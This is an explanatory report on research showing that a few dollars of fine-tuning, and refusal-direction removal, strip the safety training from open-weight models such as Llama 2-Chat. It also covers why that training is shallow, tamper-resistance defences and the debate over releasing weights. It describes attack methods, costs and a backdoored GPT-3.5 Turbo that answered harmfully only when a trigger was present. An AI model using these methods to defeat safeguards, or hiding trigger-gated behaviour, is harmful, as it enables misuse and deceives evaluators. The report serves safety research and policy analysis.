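# Evidence that cheap fine-tuning strips safety training from open-weight language models

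## How safety training is added and why a little fine-tuning can undo it

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of such a model can train it further until it stops refusing. Three research papers showed in October 2023 that this takes little effort. Further training costing under $200 largely undid the refusals of Llama 2-Chat, chat models that Meta had released to the public earlier that year.

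A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn the input text into a prediction. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Meta reports pre-training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but hasn't been trained to behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It makes the same kind of adjustment to the same weights as any later fine-tuning by someone else.

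People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can see who uses the model and can restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall it, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out.

### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta began with demonstrations. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe answer the model ought to give, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the pairs. The model picked up the pattern quickly, and after a few thousand of these demonstrations Meta moved on to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here annotators wrote a provocative prompt, compared several of the model's replies and chose the safest. Their choices trained a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a single score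 r. In its basic form the training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen reply, y_r the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls as the chosen reply's score pulls ahead of the other's. Meta kept separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, because the two aims sometimes conflict, and used the scores to push the chat model towards higher-scoring replies.

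The last step was context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, collected the safer reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. Meta used the new reply only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original reply.

Touvron and colleagues show how the model responded to one request before and after safety training. Asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version wrote a usable plea from a robbed traveller, while the final version declined and explained why. Meta also had more than 350 people probe successive versions for weaknesses and used their findings in further training.

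A company that runs a closed model can also screen prompts and replies, using anything from keyword matching to a second language model. These filters are separate software on the company's machines, so they have no effect on a copy running on someone else's. Even if a developer ships a filter with the weights, the user can leave it off. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) concludes that once the weights are public, safety training is the only safeguard left. That training is stored in the weights themselves, which the downloader can change.

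### What it takes to change the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model demands a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give h = Wx. LoRA adds a second term, in the notation of Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*:

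h = Wx + BAx

W stays frozen. Training changes only A and B, two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W.

If W measures 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67.1 million entries. At rank 8, A has 8 rows of 8,192 numbers and B has 8,192 rows of 8, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.2% of the original. (The rank is illustrative and not a setting from any of the experiments.) The product BA can still change every entry of W, but the overall change can have rank at most 8. B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the model the developer released. The finished A and B make a small file that people can share and attach to the model.

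The frozen weights still have to fit in memory. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves that. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs around 70 to 80 gigabytes with 8-bit weights, or at least 35 with 4-bit weights. They needed one graphics processor (GPU), while Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on clusters of GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

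Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to strip the safety training from the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, without using LoRA or any similar cost-saving method. Meta had reported 368,640 GPU-hours for pre-training the 13-billion-parameter model. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times as much.

The ratio compares the cost of removing safety training with the cost of pre-training, not with the cost of the safety training itself, which Gade and colleagues do not estimate. Touvron and colleagues describe several months of work on fine-tuning as a whole, with 27,540 written demonstrations and over a million human comparisons, most of them about helpfulness. All fine-tuning is cheap compared with pre-training, so the ratio cannot show that safety training is especially fragile. It does show how much pre-training the downloader gets for free.

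### Why a few examples are enough

The usual explanation is that safety training mostly changes whether a model answers and leaves what it knows in place. On this account, someone removing the training does not have to teach the model how fraud works, only change its decision about whether to answer. Meta chose not to remove toxic text from the pre-training data, partly so that the model could later be used for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Touvron and colleagues say they tried to "diminish any capabilities" for misuse as well as to make the model avoid such topics, but later evidence suggests that the training mainly produced avoidance.

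In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared where base models and their fine-tuned versions store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced pieces of its internal state, one at a time, with the corresponding pieces from a true statement. If a swap moved the model's verdict from false towards true, that location carried the fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the maps of these locations in the base and final chat models was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. The two models did differ in their refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, with a shared core, so refusal is better described as involving more than one direction.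 Du and colleagues tested simple facts about cities, numbers and translations. It is reasonable to extrapolate that hazardous technical knowledge survives in the same way, but they did not measure this.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the decision whether to answer is concentrated at the very start of a reply. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but that rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model trained on enough human text can already continue a refusal once it is given the opening.

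To see whether safety training really takes this shortcut, they fed the same harmful answers to the chat and base models and compared their predictions token by token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

summed over every possible next token v, with p the chat model's probabilities and q the base model's. It is zero where the two agree. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so a chat model already some way into a harmful answer predicts the rest much as the base model would.

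The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If safety training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is still 1. The model then looks safe, but it is still just as likely to complete a harmful answer once the first token is in place.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes this. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples and found the largest changes at the first tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. As a check, they repeated the attack with a training rule that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original model, and the share of harmful answers reached 4.6% instead of 88.9%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026)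 also preserved refusals, by holding the model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related tokens. An attacker who has the weights would leave such a rule out, so these results are more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a defense for open-weight models.

Training on whole refusals ends up changing only their openings. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the base model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, so little is left to learn once a refusal is under way. They prove that if the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its predictions at that position to changes in the weights is less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. In measurements on two Llama models, the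 probabilities rose steeply after the opening tokens, but only to around 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealised version of what happens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) places more emphasis on the training objective, in which early tokens receive a stronger learning signal because they form part of the context for all later ones.

Neither account implies that safety training must be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly at token positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described shallow alignment as the known condition of current models, but it presented a design that moves the effect away from the first tokens. Models also seem to have the internal information that deeper safety training would need.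 *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm, read at special marker tokens inserted into the reply, grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer.

But the depth of safety training probably doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning can undo it. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2-Chat to recover from harmful openings. This extended the effect of safety training well into the reply, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it. Lyu and colleagues argue that a model tends to continue in the same vein at every position in a reply, so protecting a longer opening does not remove that tendency.

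Other work examines the model's weights and internal activity instead of positions in the reply, and much of it starts from the finding that harmless training data can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Ten safety examples brought the rate after such training back to zero, which suggests that the model could still recognize harm. When they examined the model layer by layer, they found that the signal for refusing still built up after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying built up earlier and reached a higher level. They describe safety training as routing that connects the recognition of harm to a refusal, and fine-tuning as disturbing that connection.

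They also copied the final layer's state from the intact model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token. Fine-tuning also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the same 100 examples barely reduced refusals or the MMLU score, though 5,000 examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to 44.8%. So LoRA makes removing safety training affordable but does not explain why that training is fragile.

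Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why harmless training should do this at all. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where the matrix F records how sharply the model's safe answers respond to movement in each direction. They take a few directions to be very sensitive and the rest hardly at all. Among billions of directions, a random change would almost entirely miss the sensitive ones, and that is the standard reason for expecting unrelated fine-tuning to be safe. Fine-tuning does not move at random, however. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the new task bends the path into the sensitive directions, and that the damage early in training then grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training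 multiplies that minimum by sixteen.

Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on few directions, but their measurements don't fit well with the rest of the theory, which starts from the assumption that curvature along those directions is sharp. They found that additional safety training made the directions flatter, by roughly a factor of a hundred in most layers, and that sharpness returned in the last layers only as a result of harmless fine-tuning.

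A simpler idea is that there is too little safety data relative to pre-training data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and derive that further training disturbs its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the softest stretches most. Because alignment data are orders of magnitude scarcer than pre-training data, behaviour learned in alignment is lost first. This does not by itself explain why a chat model stripped of its safety training still responds conversationally, since it learned that from the small dataset too. Presumably the new examples reinforce this behaviour because they are also conversations.

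Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave open whether the largest models fail in the same way. Ji and colleagues found that larger models are pulled back more strongly towards their pre-training behaviour, which gives little reason to expect that size alone will make safety training withstand fine-tuning.

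## The 2023 experiments and later repetitions

Two of the three teams that published in October 2023 wanted to remove as many refusals as possible without damaging the model's other abilities. The third wanted to know how little training was enough to weaken refusals, and whether customers with harmless aims could do so by accident.

### Removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat

Gade and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the 13-billion-parameter model and named the result BadLlama. Their first test used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "not ethical". Llama 2-Chat refused 99.03% of the instructions and BadLlama refused 2.11%, or 11 of the 520. With three attempts at each instruction, BadLlama refused none.

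The researchers ran the same test on WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 13B that other developers had trained to lack guardrails and posted online. It refused 13.26% of the requests, so anyone could already download a model that would attempt most harmful requests. BadLlama refused fewer requests than WizardLM-uncensored, but the difference was much smaller than the difference between BadLlama and Meta's model.

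AdvBench is a rather poor test because it includes 24 slight variations on a request for bomb-making instructions and no requests about biological weapons. Gade and colleagues therefore built RefusalBench, which has 783 prompts in seven categories of misuse, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. They wrote seed prompts by hand and had GPT-4 produce about ten similar ones from each, so the benchmark contains perhaps 70 to 80 distinct ideas.

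Three contractors judged whether each answer was a refusal, without knowing which model had produced it. They disagreed in 3% of cases, which the researchers settled. BadLlama followed about 99.5% of the instructions in most categories and 90% of those asking for hate speech. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60% to 80%, depending on the category, and Llama 2-Chat followed almost none.

A model can also answer without helping, for instance by addressing a milder question than the one in the prompt. To catch this, one person rated every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). BadLlama's averages fell between moderately and very helpful, WizardLM-uncensored was moderately helpful, and Llama 2-Chat scored zero. BadLlama did slightly worse than Llama 2-Chat on most of eight benchmarks of general ability and slightly better on one.

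Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on a single GPU to fine-tune all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The largest was the most capable open-weight model at its release. After fine-tuning, it refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench instructions and 5 of the 783 RefusalBench prompts. The original model had refused 744 of the RefusalBench prompts. A human annotator read all of the fine-tuned model's RefusalBench answers and added any refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed.

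They also wrote 103 prompts about copyright, a subject they had left out of the training data. The refusal rate over all 886 prompts was 1.9%, which implies about a dozen refusals on copyright. The tendency to answer had mostly carried over to this new subject, although many of these prompts were fairly harmless.

The 70B model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Gains this small are best treated as no change. When Lermen and colleagues later fine-tuned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, its scores on both tests fell by less than one percentage point.

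One of their comparisons makes the effect of fine-tuning look smaller. With a simple, fixed change to the prompts and no training, the original Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35% to 55% of AdvBench prompts. The fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none under the same conditions. For someone who already knew the prompt change, fine-tuning therefore removed refusals on the remaining third to half of the prompts, not on nearly all of them, though it also made the prompt change almost unnecessary.

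A fourth team, Yang and colleagues (2023), reached a similar result that month in *Shadow Alignment*. They trained the 7B and 13B chat models on 100 harmful questions with answers. Gade and colleagues report that the models then gave harmful completions for 98.5% and 99.5% of 200 test examples.

### How little training is enough

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. To fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, they uploaded training examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which lets customers fine-tune a closed model without receiving its weights.

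The researchers based their test set on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. They took 11 categories of prohibited use and wrote or collected 30 harmful instructions for each, 330 in total. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the policy, the instruction and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

The experiments used three kinds of fine-tuning data. The first was openly harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was ten conversations with no overtly harmful content that trained the model to put obedience to the user first. The third was ordinary public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images.

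| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest result) | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | not tested |

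The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt alone cannot explain the increases. This matters most for the obedience examples, where the system prompt told the model to obey. With that prompt and no fine-tuning, neither model gave any answers that scored 5.

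Gade and colleagues mistakenly describe the 50.0% as the result of ten generations per prompt, but ten was the number of training examples. Qi and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so repeated attempts would have added little or nothing.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's checks on uploaded training data did not stop any of the attacks. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning on its own systems and let customers choose only the number of passes through the data, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat were not fine-tuned in the same way. The table therefore does not show that GPT-3.5 Turbo had weaker safety training than Llama 2-Chat.

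The ordinary datasets did much less damage than the harmful examples, but they affect far more people, since many customers fine-tune models for innocent purposes and may not test for refusals afterwards. With every ordinary dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with requests on other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pre-training data may be responsible.

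They also tried to limit the damage by mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and 100 safety examples together, the harmfulness rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples and 1.8% before fine-tuning. With the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. A company with a fine-tuning API could add such examples to every customer's data, but it couldn't do this for people who download public weights and fine-tune them themselves.

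### What the scores leave out

Searching for refusal phrases takes little effort, but the result depends on the list of phrases. Lermen and colleagues needed a different list for Mixtral because its refusals are worded differently from Llama 2-Chat's. Fine-tuning can also change a model's wording. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with the model's style. An undercount makes the removal of safety training look more complete than it is. BadLlama's 2.11% on AdvBench is therefore less certain than its results on RefusalBench, where people read the answers.

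An answer can also be harmless without being a refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 answers by refusal phrases and with Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, more than a tenth. Of these, 92% contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), harmful fine-tuning greatly reduced refusals under every method tested, yet a keyword-based harm score fell for two of them. The paper treats this as a failing of the keywords and recommends reporting refusals and content safety separately.

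Harmfulness scores take the content into account, but they depend on the judge. Qi and colleagues ran several automatic tools on the 100 hand-checked harmful examples from their own training data. Their GPT-4 judge gave every example the top score of 5, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21, Perspective 17 and Detoxify 27. GPT-4 was clearly the better judge here, but a team relying on one of the other tools could have concluded that most of the same answers were acceptable.

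A safety test can also miss harmful behavior introduced by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Its harmfulness rate on the test was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

None of these methods establishes that an answer is correct. A layperson or GPT-4 can recognize that a reply looks like detailed instructions for a crime without knowing whether the instructions would work. The stable MMLU scores are indirect evidence that the models kept their knowledge, but MMLU uses multiple-choice questions, and a model might do well on those and still write a useless plan. The 2023 experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals and much weaker evidence about how useful the resulting answers are to a criminal.

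Numbers from different papers are also hard to compare. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, counted 11 ways of measuring success among papers on such attacks. A 2% refusal rate in one paper and an 80% harmfulness rate in another could describe models that behave similarly.

### Later models

The central finding has held up. Researchers have since repeated it on newer models, with cheaper methods and stricter tests.

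Volkov removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. The 8B version took five minutes and cost less than $0.50. Newer methods reduced the times to about 30 minutes for the 70B model and one minute for the 8B model. The modified models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability. On HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful prompts, the attack succeeded about as often as the best prompt-based attacks, although it did poorly on requests for copyrighted text.

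The fall from $200 to $2.50 partly reflects different accounting. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of generating their training data, whereas Volkov reused data from the two earlier projects and counted only GPU time. But computing time also fell, from tens of hours for the original BadLlama to under one hour for a model five times as large. Volkov warns that a model with a high success rate may produce gibberish, because the measure counts attempts to answer regardless of their quality. At publication, the only quality check was by eye, and the harmful answers looked reasonable.

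One of the methods Volkov compared finds the model's refusal direction and removes it, without any training. Models altered this way, often called "abliterated", are now in circulation. In a pilot test published by the Combating Terrorism Center, they had almost no guardrails left.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) used jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, prompt wording that weakens refusals. The model learns to comply whenever a prompt uses that wording. The researchers suspect the method works well because it concentrates the training on one weak point. They applied it to a 70-billion-parameter open-weight version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and, through fine-tuning APIs, to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

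Murphy and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that gives credit for specific and convincing answers as well as for compliance. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. One version of the DeepSeek model scored above 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped badly. They reported a lower-scoring version instead, after checking that it typically gave detailed answers.

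To guard against this problem, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. In every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Not all of that was due to the attacks, because a few models already complied often. Unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64.

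When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for the most harmful score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model will comply with any request but may not be able to help much.

Jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score in 14 of the 21 models, but its average was only slightly higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA, so the simple approach of 2023 still works almost as well. Larger models were no harder to strip of safety training. With LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* likewise reports, from tests of the Llama 3 family, that removing safeguards often makes a bigger difference in larger models.

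Later experiments have also needed only a small number of examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeated the test with ten harmful examples on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and more than 70% of harmful requests then succeeded on both. With 100 examples, Lee and colleagues reduced refusal rates from at least 91% to at most 6% on six models from 2024. They left out a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct because it refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench prompts before fine-tuning.

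Lee and colleagues also retested Llama-2-7b-Chat. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, its refusal rate fell from at least 99% to between 1% and 13% across three runs, and Llama Guard rated 63% to 97% of its answers unsafe. Qi and colleagues reported 80.0% for the same model and number of examples, which is in the middle of that range, though they used a different judge. Because the results varied so much across the three runs, small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

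Tests from late 2026 had similar results. In five models tested in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the probability that a reply would open with a refusal was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 after it. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) extends the result to Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026, whose refusals on HarmBench fell as the researchers increased the strength of a LoRA adapter. They had trained the adapter with the model's reasoning mode off, but the model still complied when they turned reasoning back on. Some of the training requests came from HarmBench, so the result is weaker evidence about requests the model had not seen.

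There is less evidence for the largest open-weight models. When Murphy and colleagues published, they had fine-tuned only the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, not the full 671-billion-parameter model.

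## Whether removable safety training is a reason to withhold weights

The researchers who stripped Llama 2-Chat in October 2023 did not call for a ban on releasing weights. Lermen and colleagues argued that developers should evaluate the risks of fine-tuning as a core part of any risk assessment before release. Gade and colleagues asked developers to address the threat when deciding whether to release. A developer could do both and still publish the model. To get from the experiments to the conclusion that a developer should keep a model's weights private, one has to accept four further claims:

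1. Developers cannot build lasting safeguards into weights that they release.
2. A stripped model, one whose safety training someone has removed, can help people do serious harm.
3. Releasing the weights adds to the risk that people already face from existing models and other tools.
4. Nobody can reverse a release.

The case for withholding a particular model holds only if all four conditions are met. A weak model is harmless enough to publish even without safeguards, and publishing a dangerous one adds little risk if an equally dangerous model is already online.

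### Whether safeguards can last

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate modification of the weights. One way to increase it is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, with a method called TAR. At each step they simulated harmful fine-tuning, measured how harmful the model had become, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified notation, the training minimises

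E[L(a(θ))] + λR(θ),

where θ is the weights, a(θ) the weights after a simulated attack a, L a measure of how far the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and R a penalty for losing ordinary abilities. E is the average over the simulated attacks and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Ordinary safety training in effect minimises L(θ), the harm before any attack, which is why it gives no protection afterwards.

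SEAM, a defence from Wang and colleagues (2025), trains the model so that weight changes that improve harmful answers also damage its general performance. This is meant to leave an attacker with a model that complies but is no longer much use.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their TAR safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas Qi and colleagues had needed only six to break Llama-2-7B-Chat's. But Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, still defeated both TAR and another defence, SEAM, though TAR held up better. Developers can train a model to resist only the attacks they have thought of, and anyone who downloads it can try others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer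 Z.AI, also warn that the usual evaluations can make such defences look more durable than they are. They add that "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, tends to leave the knowledge hidden but recoverable.

A developer can instead keep hazardous material out of the pre-training data. An attacker then has to find that material and train the model on it, not just remove the model's refusals.

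For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

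This is much better than anything achieved by training a finished model to resist, but it is not permanent. The test used 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Meta used to pre-train Llama 2, so a determined group could train on more if it could collect the material. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

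Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that it gives durable protection when it removes whole areas of science or engineering, but not when it targets very narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They also note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight models. Filtering is particularly awkward for hacking because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

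Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it sufficiently difficult. Safeguards therefore cannot last forever, but their practical value depends on how much an attacker has to spend to undo them. Removing refusals has cost a few dollars. Restoring biological knowledge that was filtered out before training seems to cost far more, at least in fairly small models.

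### How much harm a stripped model can do

The 2023 experiments mainly measured whether a model was willing to answer. Suppose a model could correctly answer a share k of hazardous questions and refuses a share r of them, whether or not it knows the answer. It then correctly answers a share k(1 − r). If, for illustration, stripping the safety training cuts the refusal rate from 95% to 2%, that share rises by 0.93k, which is 28 percentage points for a weak model with k = 0.3 and 74 for a strong one with k = 0.8. The same loss of refusals therefore matters more in a more capable model, even if its safety training is no easier to remove.

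Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), who built the Safety Gap Toolkit, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Larger models had wider gaps and, once their safeguards were removed, substantially greater dangerous capabilities. A company that tests only the intact model would see little of this capability because refusals hide it.

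Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 and rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. The modified gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

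That was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but it does little to support releasing the open-weight models of late 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. By that estimate, an open-weight model released in autumn 2026 is comparable in cybersecurity to closed models released between February and July of that year, all much newer than o3.

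Even a few months can make a large difference to particular skills. When government agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it completed a simulated attack on a network. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. An attacker would therefore have had little safety training to remove for such requests.

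For biology, the main evidence comes from precautions taken by companies with closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight models reach the same level, their developers will not be able to enforce safeguards such as filters when the models run on other people's machines. This evidence does not prove serious harm, because the companies only failed to rule out the danger, and making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill that a model does not supply.

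Hardware is also a practical obstacle for the largest open models, which it hardly was for Llama 2. Moonshot describes its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro as belonging to the 3-trillion-parameter class. At 4 bits per weight, 3 trillion weights fill 1.5 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes about 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Lermen and colleagues needed one GPU for their whole experiment. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. They note that this is only partly reassuring, because one capable team can strip a model's safety training and publish the result, so nobody else has to repeat the work. Other people would still need hardware to run the model, or access to someone else's.

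### How much risk a release adds

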